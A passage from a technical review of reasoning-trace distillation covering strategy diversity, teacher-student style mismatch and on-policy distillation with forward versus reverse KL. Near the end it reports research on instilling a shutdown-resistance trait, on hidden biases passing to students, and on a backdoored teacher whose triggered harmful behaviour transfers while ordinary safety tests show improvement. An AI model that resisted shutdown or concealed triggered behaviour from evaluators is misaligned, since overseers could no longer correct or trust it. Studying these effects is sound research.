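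The source of the questions mattered much more. The Llama student scored 72.3% with 500,000 random traces from this collection, and it reached the same score with only 10,000 traces from OpenThoughts3. The researchers think this is because most of their own questions don't resemble mathematics test problems. Finding suitable problems therefore seems a more effective first step for raising mathematics scores than selecting traces for varied moves.

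Another way to get more variety is to use several teachers. Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Stepwise Multi-Teacher Decoding*, had three reasoning models write traces together. At every step, each teacher proposes a continuation of the shared trace so far. A separate scoring model reads each proposal $s$ after the trace so far, $\tau$, and estimates how likely the known answer $a_1, \dots, a_M$ now is:

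$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(a_m \mid \tau, s, a_{<m})\right).$$

The score is the geometric mean of the answer tokens' probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. The method keeps the four best partial traces at each step and extends all of them, so an approach that looks poor at first may still be extended.

Yun and colleagues compared three teachers with one teacher, QwQ-32B, sampled at three temperatures. They also tested a simpler method that generates whole traces separately and keeps the one with the highest score. Each student trained on one trace for each of 817 problems. The table shows pass@1, averaged over 16 runs:

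| Student size and test | Whole traces, one teacher | Whole traces, three teachers | Step by step, one teacher | Step by step, three teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, AIME 2024 | 55.8% | 56.6% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| 14 billion, AIME 2024 | 72.5% | 68.1% | 73.7% | 74.8% |
| 32 billion, AIME 2024 | 74.2% | 75.0% | 75.8% | 79.6% |
| 7 billion, AIME 2025 | 40.2% | 42.1% | 42.9% | 45.6% |
| 14 billion, AIME 2025 | 54.7% | 54.6% | 59.3% | 62.3% |
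| 32 billion, AIME 2025 | 62.7% | 62.1% | 64.4% | 70.2% |

Choosing whole traces from three teachers instead of one lowered the average score by 0.3 points, so having more teachers did not help by itself. Having three teachers build traces together raised the average by 3.1 points over using one, and the largest student beat all of its teachers.

This gain may not come only from combining strategies, because the joint traces were also better. With three teachers, 93.1% of the traces reached the right answer, compared with 90.0% for one teacher, and their average score $S$ was also higher. How the steps are chosen matters about as much as the number of teachers. When a standard step-checking model picked the steps, the largest student's scores fell from 79.6% to 75.0% on AIME 2024 and from 70.2% to 64.6% on AIME 2025.

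Each student saw only one trace per problem, so it never saw two ways to solve the same problem, but it may still have seen a wider range of methods across problems. Yun and colleagues report only pass@1 for these students, which doesn't show whether they could solve more problems with repeated attempts.

One failed variant shows that combining ideas can do more harm than good. GPT-5 mini merged the three teachers' finished traces into one, keeping the parts that agreed. Of these merged traces, 91.2% had correct answers, but they were short and no longer showed any trying and revising. The 32-billion-parameter student trained on them fell from 71.6% to 12.7% on AIME 2024.

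### Training on wrong answers or on few problems

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found that training on wrong solutions or on a small set of problems hardly hurts students, which suggests that students don't need varied examples of good mathematics. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 traces for each of 3,000 problems, 22,222 with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. Students trained only on the wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the correct ones, and 94.7% of their improvement over the untrained models.

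Qwen3-4B-Base improved on the training problems from 13.1% to 34.6% after training on wrong traces and to 36.4% after training on correct ones, so the students didn't simply memorise the wrong answers.

The wrong traces also came from harder problems on average, because hard problems produce more wrong traces. Training on harder problems might have made up for some of the harm. Many wrong traces probably also contain mostly sound reasoning with one mistake.

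In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues varied the number of problems while keeping the total number of attempts at about 64,000. At one extreme, the teacher made 128 attempts at each of 500 problems, and at the other, 4 attempts at each of 16,000. Students trained on the attempts that passed the correctness filter had almost the same average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks in both cases.

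Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 444 problems that it had already solved in at least seven of eight attempts, and Qwen3-14B-Base on 643 such problems. Both models improved about as much as they did when trained on 3,000 random problems. The researchers argue from this that trace distillation mostly teaches a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and continuing through a long derivation, and that most of the mathematics comes from the student's existing knowledge.

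If this is right, a teacher's narrow choice of methods should matter less, since the student isn't relying on the traces to learn them. The experiments show that a student doesn't need many different problems, but none of them changed the variety of strategies, so they don't show whether it needs different solutions. The 128 traces for one problem might use several methods or all use the same one, and 500 competition problems may already require most of the standard techniques.

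Yu and colleagues also measured only pass@1, the average accuracy over sampled solutions. The solution-divergence study found a difference of only 1.4 points in pass@1, even though it deliberately chose the most and least varied solutions. A student could lose rare strategies and several points at pass@10, and Yu and colleagues would not have detected it.

Another negative result is even less informative about strategies. Shin, Buriek and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols*, selected training examples for a model that answers questions about images. Balancing them across topics or clusters of similar examples didn't beat choosing examples of suitable difficulty. In one comparison, the difficulty filter scored 46.4% and the best diversity method scored 45.3%.

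Most of the diversity variants had only one run, and on another dataset the random baseline varied by about a point between runs. Some diversity methods also did better than random selection. Most importantly, Shin and colleagues varied the kinds of question rather than the ways of solving each one. Their results give good reason to doubt that "diverse data" is always better, but they don't test the claim about strategies.

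### Problems that students still miss

Another way to look for a limit is to examine the problems that students can't solve. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different numbers of R1's correct traces and tested the resulting models on AIME 2024. They grouped the 30 problems by how often various models solved them: four were easy, ten medium, twelve hard and four extremely hard. Each model made eight attempts per problem.

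| Model | Hard problems | Extremely hard problems | All problems, pass@1 | All problems, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0% | 0.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| 500 traces | 11.5% | 0.0% | 45.0% | 63.3% |
| 2,000 traces | 38.5% | 0.0% | 59.6% | 83.0% |
| 5,000 traces | 47.9% | 0.0% | 62.9% | 77.0% |
| 10,000 traces | 52.1% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 83.0% |
| 20,000 traces | 49.0% | 0.0% | 63.8% | 80.0% |
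| R1, the teacher | 78.1% | 9.4% | 78.8% | 90.0% |

The zeros are weaker evidence of a limit than they appear, because the teacher hardly does better on those four problems, with three correct answers in 32 attempts (9.4%). A teacher that almost never solves a problem can't provide many good examples of how to solve it, however varied its strategies are.

On the other problems, the students came close to their teacher's coverage. With 2,000 traces, the student solved 83% of all problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 90% for R1, a difference of about two problems. More traces raised pass@1 but not pass@8. These students mostly lacked the ability to solve a problem reliably.

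Reliability and strategy aren't always separate, though. One hard problem gives a tetrahedron whose opposite edges have lengths $\sqrt{41}$, $\sqrt{80}$ and $\sqrt{89}$, and asks for the distance from an interior point to the faces, given that all four distances are equal. Sun and colleagues split the problem into parts and tested two public models that other groups had fine-tuned on small sets of traces. Both models always got the last two parts right but had trouble with the volume, which the researchers had them compute with the Cayley–Menger determinant. One model failed all eight times and the other succeeded twice.

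Sun and colleagues describe this as a problem of computation, and QwQ-32B did in fact get the volume right every time. But putting the tetrahedron inside a 4 × 5 × 8 box, as one model in the *FlowBalance* study did, avoids nearly all the computation. The tetrahedron fits because

$$4^2 + 5^2 = 41, \qquad 4^2 + 8^2 = 80, \qquad 5^2 + 8^2 = 89.$$

The tetrahedron's edges are diagonals of the box's faces, so it takes up exactly a third of the box and its volume is $160/3$. The fourth premise depends on cases like this, where a student that knows only the determinant method can fail but one that notices the box would succeed. The premise is hard to confirm from test scores, however, because a student can also fix the same failure by learning to calculate better.

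A similar example is an extremely hard problem about a regular octagon. Each corner is red or blue with equal probability, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place where a red one had been. R1 keeps trying inclusion–exclusion over the rotation angles, which gets complicated. Counting by the number of blue corners is easier.

With three blue corners, there are only six ordered pairs of different blue corners, and each pair rules out one rotation. The octagon has seven rotations besides leaving it in place, so at least one always works. The same argument covers fewer than three. That gives

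$$1 + 8 + 28 + 56 = 93$$

good colourings with at most three blue corners. With four, 22 colourings work, and with five or more none can. The probability is therefore $115/256$.

Sun and colleagues cite this as an example of R1's rigid habits, and a student trained on its traces will probably tend to make the same choice. But choosing a better strategy might not be enough, because R1 often rushes to a wrong answer on the full problem after a long trace, even though it can count the colourings with four blue corners correctly when asked about them separately.

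The researchers also compared the students' solutions to the medium problems with R1's. A judge model rated about half of the students' solutions almost identical to R1's and the rest mostly similar, whichever area of mathematics the students had trained on. This is further evidence that students use their teacher's approach, although many of these problems may have only one natural solution. Sun and colleagues never trained a student on more varied strategies, so their study can't show how many of the missed problems a student would solve after such training.

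### Whether a teacher can widen a student's range

Training on a single teacher's traces can also increase the number of problems a student can solve. In the table above, 2,000 of R1's traces raised pass@8 from 33% to 83%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* contrasts the higher pass@k of DeepSeek's student with reinforcement learning, which improved pass@1 but left models with a lower pass@k than before training when $k$ was large. A student may therefore lose some variety from distillation and still be able to solve many more problems than before.

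This wider reach could come from the teacher's knowledge even though Yu and colleagues found that already-solved problems were enough for large improvements. Those improvements were in average accuracy, not in how many problems a model can solve at all. Perhaps a teacher's style makes a student more reliable, and its knowledge lets the student solve new problems.

Sun and colleagues' results complicate this explanation. They trained separate students on 1,000 long traces from a single area of mathematics and tested each on all 30 AIME problems, with 32 attempts per problem. The student trained only on algebra solved 83.3% of the problems at least once, compared with 86.7% for a student trained on a mixture of areas and 90.0% for one trained only on geometry. The algebra traces probably taught the first student little about geometry or counting, so most of its improvement in those areas presumably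 came from learning to reason at length with methods it already knew.

So these students could gain a lot from traces that covered a narrow part of mathematics. The fourth premise could still hold for the remaining problems, where a student works at length with its usual method and never tries the one that would succeed.

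## Mismatch between teacher and student

Training on sound and varied traces can still give poor results if the traces differ too much from how the student already reasons. This is the main alternative to the explanations so far, because it attributes the poor results to the pairing of teacher and student rather than to the traces themselves. There is good evidence that such a mismatch can harm models that already reason well, but most of it comes from programming and science questions, and the results for mathematics are mixed.

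### Too hard or merely unfamiliar

A student faces a *capacity gap* when it is too weak to carry out the steps in the teacher's trace. A strong teacher might multiply 37 by 48 in a single step, and a small model that copies this format will often get the product wrong. In a *style gap*, the student could solve the problem but normally reasons in a different format from the teacher's. A model that normally writes numbered steps and full formulas may do worse when it writes terse notes like its teacher's, even if it can carry out every step.

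Differences in style between teacher and student can account for most of the training loss. Suppose a student assigns a probability of 0.9 to 95% of the tokens in a 6,000-token trace, and 0.01 to the other 5%, which are mostly unfamiliar connecting phrases. The familiar tokens add about 5,700 × 0.105 = 600 to the loss, and the unfamiliar ones add about 300 × 4.6 = 1,380. Nearly 70% of the loss then comes from 5% of the tokens, whether or not they matter to the mathematics.

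### Small students and long traces

Researchers knew about capacity gaps from older forms of distillation. In February 2025, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, reported one for reasoning traces. They trained ten Qwen and Llama students on solutions to MATH problems. One comparison set long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview against short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the other set a 72-billion-parameter teacher against a 3-billion-parameter one. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

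| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
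| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Short traces worked better for every student with up to 3 billion parameters, and long traces for every larger student. The paper also concludes that students with up to 3 billion parameters learn better from a small teacher and larger students from a large one, but in its results the small teacher was better only for students with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Both 3-billion-parameter students did slightly better with the large teacher.

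It isn't clear whether these results reflect a gap in knowledge or in style. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had less trouble with long traces than a general model of the same size, which suggests that the general model lacked knowledge. But the tokens whose ranking changed most during training were words such as "wait", "But" and "Let", which reflect style.

The study also doesn't report how the students scored before training. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated the experiments on the Qwen students with the same data and added those scores. In most cases, training had made the student worse, so when students trained on short traces scored higher, it was often only because short traces had done less damage. If a student were merely too weak to learn from a trace,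 we might expect its score to stay about the same, so a fall suggests that training disrupted skills it already had.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then looked for tasks where distillation does help, picking 15 from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning puzzles, on which the teachers were far better than the students. If there is a capacity gap, the weaker teacher should be better for the smallest students, and its advantage should shrink for larger ones. Of the tasks where training helped, 8 out of 11 showed this pattern when the teachers differed in size, but only 2 out of 10 did when they differed in trace length. Where one teacher was clearly more accurate, its students were as good or better. That teacher also supplied more correct traces, so the result is useful for choosing a teacher but doesn't rule out a capacity gap.

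In mathematics, small students have continued to do worse after training on long traces than on short ones. In *MI-Distillation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-3B averaged 37.8% over seven benchmarks after training on short traces and 32.3% after training on long ones. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 30.7% and 27.7%, respectively. Part of the gap may come from a limit of 8,192 tokens on generated text, which could cut off the output of a student that has learned to write at length.

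Tests of one proposed remedy, mixing long and short traces, have given conflicting results. Li and colleagues used one long trace for every four short ones and raised Qwen2.5-3B's average to 45.9%, compared with 43.4% for short traces alone. Lan and colleagues used the same ratio and student but got 34.6%, below their result for short traces.

Lan and colleagues instead made teachers of intermediate style by averaging the weights of a short-reasoning model and a long-reasoning one:

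$$\theta_\lambda = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{short}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{long}}.$$

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B scored 54.1% after training on traces from the long-reasoning model ($\lambda = 0$) and 62.2% after training on traces from the short-reasoning model ($\lambda = 1$). Its best score was 63.5%, at $\lambda = 0.4$. Most of the gain came from moving away from the longest traces, since the best score is only 1.3 points above the score with the short-reasoning model's traces.

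Their method for choosing among correct traces is better evidence that mismatch matters. Let $S_i$ be the student's loss on token $i$ before training, and $U_i$ the total probability it gives to tokens it considers more likely than that one. A trace's score is

$$\frac{\sum_i S_i\,(1-U_i)^4}{\sum_i S_i}.$$

A token that the student ranks first counts in full. If the tokens ranked above it hold half of the probability, it counts for a sixteenth. The score is therefore high when the surprising parts of a trace are still ones the student might have generated. Choosing the highest-scoring traces from a pool of correct ones gave 66.2% on MATH-500, compared with 63.3% for random choice and 59.0% for the lowest-scoring traces from the same pool.

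### A strong teacher with a weak student

Traces can also be too short for a student. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on about 10,000 questions about long documents, with answers from one of three teachers. They tested it on CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks in which a model has to learn rules or facts from a document and apply them. Trace lengths in the table are medians, in tokens:

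| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's trace length | Student's trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0% | 19.7% | 3,764 | 4,109 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9% | 22.8% | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9% | 19.8% | 2,821 | 2,936 |
| None (untrained student) | – | 13.7% | – | 3,026 |

The strongest teacher produced the weakest student, though only by 0.1 points, or about two tasks. Kimi-K3's 6.1-point lead over GLM-5.2 disappeared in their students. All three students still improved a great deal.

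Each student wrote traces about as long as its teacher's, much as the chemistry student backtracked about as often as its teacher. Wu and colleagues argue that Kimi-K3 can do more with a short trace than its student can. In one task, the model plays a grumpy neighbour who helps install a doorbell and brushes off personal questions. When the user asks the neighbour whether he has a spare screw at his house, Kimi-K3's student answers the practical part after a 155-token trace but misses the personal part. The student of Qwen3.8-2.4T goes through the rules one by one in 408 tokens and gets both parts right.

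Another possible explanation is that Qwen3.8-2.4T, which belongs to the student's own model family, writes in a style more familiar to the student. A later experiment in the same study suggests that length matters too. The researchers took the best student, which had learned from a Qwen teacher, and trained it further by reinforcement learning with a penalty for long traces. Its median trace fell to 4,012 tokens and its score to 20.9%, both close to the figures for Kimi-K3's student. The penalty may have changed more than length, but the result makes family style less likely to be the full explanation.

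These results fit with Li and colleagues' if the capacity gap is about how much a student must do at each step. A step can be too hard for a small model either because a long trace gives it too much to keep track of or because a compact trace makes it do too much at once.

### Rewriting in the student's style

If the student can do the reasoning and the trouble is style, putting the same content in its own words should help. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested this in July 2026 with Qwen3.5-4B. Their aim was to teach it a trait, either concern for animal welfare or a tendency to argue against being shut down. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of every response, and then various models rewrote it with more explicit reasoning. The table shows accuracy on the GPQA science questions after training on each rewrite:

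| Model that rewrote the responses | Animal welfare | Self-preservation |
|---|---|---|
| The student itself | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet-5 | 57.1–60.4% across both traits | |

The untrained student scored between 72.7% and 74.2%. Training on rewrites by the student itself or a larger model from the same family lowered the score by about 5 points, and training on rewrites by outside models lowered it two to three times as much. The drop was larger when the student assigned the text a lower probability, and it did not track the rewriter's capability. De la Fuente and Conmy call this comparison observational because changing the rewriter changes more than its distance from the student.

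The gentler rewrites also sometimes instilled a weaker trait, as when Qwen3.6-27B rather than GPT-4.1 rewrote the animal-welfare responses. In the same setting, accuracy on MATH fell by a similar amount whether or not the student had written the rewrites, so the result for science questions doesn't carry over to mathematics.

A second experiment suggests that the lost ability is often still there. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 of Claude Opus's reasoning traces and responses, which applied a philosophy of impermanence to a range of questions. They then tried several changes to the training data:

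| Training data | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Opus traces | 48.0% |
| Opus traces, ignoring the 5% of tokens that most surprised Qwen | 63.3% |
| Opus traces mixed with 2,956 of Qwen's own answers | 68.7% |
| Opus traces mixed with Sonnet's answers to the same prompts | 38.9% |

These scores come from different test sessions, so small differences mean little. Qwen's own answers were to ordinary requests and can't have taught it much science, so they must have helped it keep using abilities it already had. Sonnet's answers to the same requests didn't help, so adding general-purpose examples isn't enough.

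Adding Qwen's answers after the Opus traces also restored Qwen's accuracy, to 71.2%, but mostly erased the behaviour it had learned from the traces. Part of the original drop in accuracy came from questions the model didn't finish. When the experiment was run with all the weights updated, the model trained only on Opus traces gave a usable answer about 71% of the time, compared with 98% before training. It also did worse on the questions it finished.

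### Splitting capability from style

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, developed a method called TESSY that tries to keep the teacher's ideas and the student's style. It divides a trace into capability tokens, such as code, numbers and solution steps, and style tokens, such as "wait" or "Okay, let's see". For each token $y_i$,

$$y_i \sim \begin{cases} P_{\text{teacher}} & \text{if it is a capability token,} \\ P_{\text{student}} & \text{if it is a style token.} \end{cases}$$

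Nobody knows in advance whether the next token will be style or content, so the two models take turns. The student first writes up to 20 tokens. A small classifier then finds where the text turns from style to content, and TESSY deletes everything after that point. The teacher continues, and a second classifier cuts off the teacher's text where style begins again. This repeats until the reasoning is finished, and then the student writes the final answer. About 78% of the tokens come from the teacher.

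Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which could already reason well, on 80,000 programming questions, with GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher:

| Test | Before training | Teacher's traces | TESSY traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench-Pro (programming) | 25.4% | 22.1% | 36.7% |
| OJBench (programming) | 18.8% | 8.7% | 25.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 76.7% | 76.9% | 80.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 69.2% | 66.5% | 70.1% |
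| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 69.8% | 67.8% | 69.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 60.2% | 55.8% | 59.3% |

Training on the teacher's own traces made the student much worse at OJBench, while training on TESSY's made it better. TESSY's advantage over the teacher's traces was smaller when the teacher was more similar to the student. It was about 17 points with GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher, 3.5 with R1, and 1.1 with Qwen3-235B, a larger model from the student's family. A style gap between teacher and student would produce this order.

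But TESSY also changes the quality of the traces. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, its combined traces scored 11 points higher on OJBench than the teacher's alone, apparently because the student's phrases led the teacher to finish sooner. The teacher scored slightly higher than TESSY only when it could write 64,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues didn't filter the training traces for correctness, so the teacher-only set may have contained more failed or unfinished solutions. A fairer comparison would keep only correct, finished traces from both methods.

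Training a student on traces in its own words can still lower its scores. Qwen3-8B wrote traces after seeing the teacher's answer, and training on them lowered its score to 14.2% on OJBench and 62.3% on AIME 2025. The traces were in a familiar style but rationalised an answer the model had already seen, so the loss looks more like an effect of showing it the answer than of a style mismatch.

### Human-written solutions

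Human-written solutions can create the same problem, because they also differ from what the student would write and often leave out steps. In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the human solutions to GSM8K's test problems. After one full pass, the model did worse on those problems than before training.

In one problem, the model had to find the height of the smallest of three trees. The tallest is 108 feet, the middle one is 6 feet less than half of that, and the smallest is a quarter of the height of the middle one. Before training, the model halved 108 to get 54, subtracted 6, divided by 4 and correctly answered 12. After training, it imitated the short human solutions, wrote $108/2 - 6 = 60$ on one line and answered 15.

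This result comes from one small model and very terse solutions, so it doesn't show that human writing is always harmful. Still, Mendes and colleagues found that training directly on experts' AIME solutions made a larger model worse. The gold-data run described earlier, which left Qwen3-8B at 90.8% on MATH-500, adds little here because people may not have written its responses. None of these experiments compared human and model solutions of equal length and detail.

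The damage may be temporary. Hübotter and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on QwQ-32B's traces for problems from two mathematics contests and tested it on the same problems. Its accuracy dropped to nearly zero and began to rise only after hundreds of training steps. After 200 steps, the model kept repeating "actually". Yet OpenThinker3-7B, which is the same model trained to convergence on a large set of QwQ-32B's traces, reasons well. Some reports of harm may therefore come from stopping training too early. However, longer training doesn't always fix the problem, since the student that got worse on GPT-OSS-120B's traces had trained for up to nine passes.

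In mathematics, using a teacher closer to the student may make little difference once training has gone well. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on correct traces from either a version of the same model improved by reinforcement learning or the stronger Qwen3-14B. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the students averaged 51.3% with traces from the closer model and 50.3% with traces from Qwen3-14B, compared with 42.7% before training. A mixture with 70% of the traces from the closer model reached 51.9%.

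On general reasoning, the student trained on the closer model's traces had a higher average score than the one trained on Qwen3-14B's, and the student trained on the mixture did best. Answer format may explain some of this. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, Qwen3-14B's student scored 1.1%, far below chance, so it must often have failed to answer in the expected form. On BIG-Bench Hard, the same student beat the closer model's student by 42.1% to 33.8%. The mixture also combines two models' ways of solving problems, so its advantage could come from variety as well as closeness.

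### Telling mismatch from bias and lost diversity

Mismatch, an inherited flaw and lost diversity can all lower a student's score, but they predict different results in other tests:

| Test | Mismatch | Inherited flaw | Lost diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the traces in the student's style, keeping every step | Accuracy recovers | The flaw remains | Strategies stay few |
| Train a different student on the same traces | The harm depends on the student | The same flaw tends to appear | The same strategies tend to dominate |
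| Read many of the student's solutions to one problem | Many are incoherent, unfinished or wrong in new ways | The teacher's mistake or shortcut recurs | Sound solutions repeat one method |
| Compare pass@1 with pass@k | Pass@1 falls, and pass@k may partly recover | Both can fall | Pass@k falls or lags, even if pass@1 rises |

The rewriting test works only if the student changes the style but not the mathematics, so it must not correct false steps or add missing ones. Briefly training the student on its own answers is a less decisive test, because it might also weaken a habit copied from the teacher.

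An unfamiliar teacher can't explain the penalty described earlier for traces written with the answer shown, because Qwen3-8B had written those traces itself. Mismatch is also an unlikely explanation for Gemma's falling pass@k on GSM8K, because its pass@1 was rising at the same time.

The medical student model's new factual errors are harder to classify. If Jiang and colleagues' explanation is right, the errors come from a capacity gap between teacher and student, and rewriting the traces in the student's style would help only if the rewrite also removed the claims the student couldn't support.

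## Training on the student's own attempts

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the traces and the teacher scores them, so the student never has to copy text in an unfamiliar style. The most common version also makes students slow to pick up errors that they almost never make on their own. However, it doesn't stop them from picking up hidden traits or errors that they already make occasionally, and it can leave their solutions less varied than the teacher's.

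### How the teacher scores an attempt

Training repeats three steps. The student samples a trace for a problem. The teacher calculates the probability it assigns to each token in the trace, given the preceding text. The update then raises the student's probability for tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does, and lowers it for the rest.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Directed Distillation*, write the score for a token $y$ as

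$$A_y = \log p_T(y) - \log \pi_\theta(y),$$

where $p_T$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token. The loss for that token is $-A_y \log \pi_\theta(y)$, with $A_y$ held fixed during the update. Suppose a student starts a geometry solution with the word "Coordinates", to which it gave a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives that word 0.2, the score is −0.92, and the student becomes less likely to start this way.

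Trace distillation only shows the student what to write after text that the teacher wrote. A student that makes an early mistake in its own solution has to continue from a situation it never saw in training. On-policy distillation gives it practice in those situations by training it on its own attempts. It also needs no correctness filter, since the teacher can score a wrong attempt as easily as a right one. But developers need the teacher's probabilities as well as its text, and they have to generate new attempts throughout training. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers used on-policy distillation with several teachers.

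### Forward and reverse KL

The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on which distribution comes first. For the next token, the forward and reverse versions are

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_v p_T(v) \log \frac{p_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{p_T(v)}.$$

Trace distillation minimises forward KL, which pushes the student to cover everything the teacher does. Reverse KL instead is very large when the student does something the teacher almost never does. The average of $-A_y$ over the student's own tokens is exactly the reverse KL.

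Suppose a teacher solves a type of geometry problem with coordinates 60% of the time and with a classical argument 39% of the time, and mixes the two into nonsense in the remaining 1%. A small student can't copy this exactly. It can keep both strategies and often muddle them, or it can settle on one:

| Model | Coordinates | Classical argument | Muddle | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
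| Teacher | 60% | 39% | 1% | – | – |
| Student that keeps both | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Student that settles on one | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.13 | 0.44 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that keeps both strategies, and reverse KL is lower for the one that settles on coordinates. *E²-OPSD* (2026) calls these tendencies mode covering and mode seeking. A student that could match the teacher exactly would score zero on both, so the choice between them matters only when the student can't match the teacher or is still far from doing so.

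The two versions also learn at different speeds. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, consider a choice between two options, where the student picks one of them with probability $p$ and the teacher picks it with probability $q$. With learning rate $\eta$, the student's log-odds for that option change at the rates

$$\text{reverse: } 2\eta\, p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right), \qquad \text{forward: } 2\eta\,(q-p).$$

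If the teacher picks the option 20% of the time and the student picks it 0.07% of the time, forward KL pushes the student toward it about 50 times as strongly as reverse KL does. A student trained with reverse KL can therefore be slow to adopt something it almost never does, whether that is a mistake or a good idea.

### Errors that are rare in the student

Li and colleagues tested this with an artificial error. They trained teachers to score eight items in a list but to stop after the seventh in about 20% of their outputs. The students did this in at most one of 808 samples. The researchers then ran 42 steps of on-policy distillation with each divergence, and also fine-tuned students on text the teachers had written. The table shows how many percentage points each student's error rate rose:

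| Student | Teacher's error rate | On-policy, reverse KL | On-policy, forward KL | Teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4% | <0.05 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 22.0% | <0.05 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.0% | 0 | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 | 22.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 | 20.0 |

Reverse KL protects the student because it makes only small updates to rare choices. Training on its own attempts isn't what protects the student, since the error still transferred under forward KL. When the researchers enlarged reverse KL's updates to match forward KL's, only at the point where the list could end early, the error transferred in every run on both pairs of models tested.

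The protection has several limits:

- It can wear off. When training lasted 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs acquired the error at the teacher's rate.
- It requires the error to be extremely rare. Qwen3 students that already made it in 0.11% of their samples reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps, while those that made it in 0.05% did not.
- A correction can bring an error with it. One student often continued past the end of the list, and learning from the faulty teacher to stop also taught it to stop too early.

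These were mostly tests of a single decision in a formatting task. In longer training on mathematics, students adopted phrases from the teacher that they had never used before, so reverse KL doesn't keep out a teacher's style. The inherited list error was also easy to miss in Qwen3 because it didn't show up when the researchers always chose the most probable next token, so developers should also test sampled outputs.

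Hidden traits seem to pass on more easily when students train on their own attempts than when they train on the teacher's text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared students that trained on a biased teacher's numbers with students that wrote the data themselves and learned from the teacher's probabilities. The second, on-policy group picked up the teacher's preference more consistently and with less training. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which used a symmetric divergence instead of reverse KL, also found that on-policy training needed far fewer samples to instil a bias than training on a fixed set of the teacher's outputs. A preference may slightly shift the probabilities of many common tokens. If so, the student's slowness to learn rare choices would offer little protection.

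A deliberately compromised teacher can pass on worse behaviour. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which the teacher behaved harmfully whenever a prompt contained a trigger. The student learned this behaviour from prompts with the trigger, but became better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement.

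### Teacher hacking

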